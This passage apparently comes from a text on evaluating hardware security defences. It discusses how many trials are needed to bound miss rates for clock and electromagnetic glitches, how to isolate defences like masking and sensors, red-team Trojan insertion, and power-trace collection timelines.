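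These comparisons need many trials. If a defence catches every fault in n attempts, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The design that Lee and colleagues describe detected all 3 million clock glitches in the test, so its miss rate for glitches like these is below one in a million. It also detected all 100,000 electromagnetic glitches, but with fewer trials the upper limit on the miss rate is higher, at three in 100,000.

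The team would also have to separate the effect of a defence from that of a new layout, since recompiling a circuit can change both its leakage and its slowest path. They could put all four defences on the chip and switch them on and off without recompiling. This works for noise, sensors and checksums, while for masking the team can stop the random number generator, as Dubey and colleagues did in their control experiment. The team should then build the most important versions separately, several times each with different placements, because a real product would contain only the blocks it uses.

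The attackers should know which defences are present and be able to adapt to them, for example by retraining on noisy traces. A separate group should insert the Trojans, so that the defenders do not know what to look for. The complete design should also face combined attacks, such as a voltage drop aimed at the random number generator while the attacker records power traces.

Dubey and colleagues collected 2 million traces a week for BoMaNet. At that rate, the power measurements alone would take 12 weeks for the 12 versions, or 24 weeks at two temperatures. A team with less time could start by testing noise and sensors together, since they are the pair most likely to interfere with each other.
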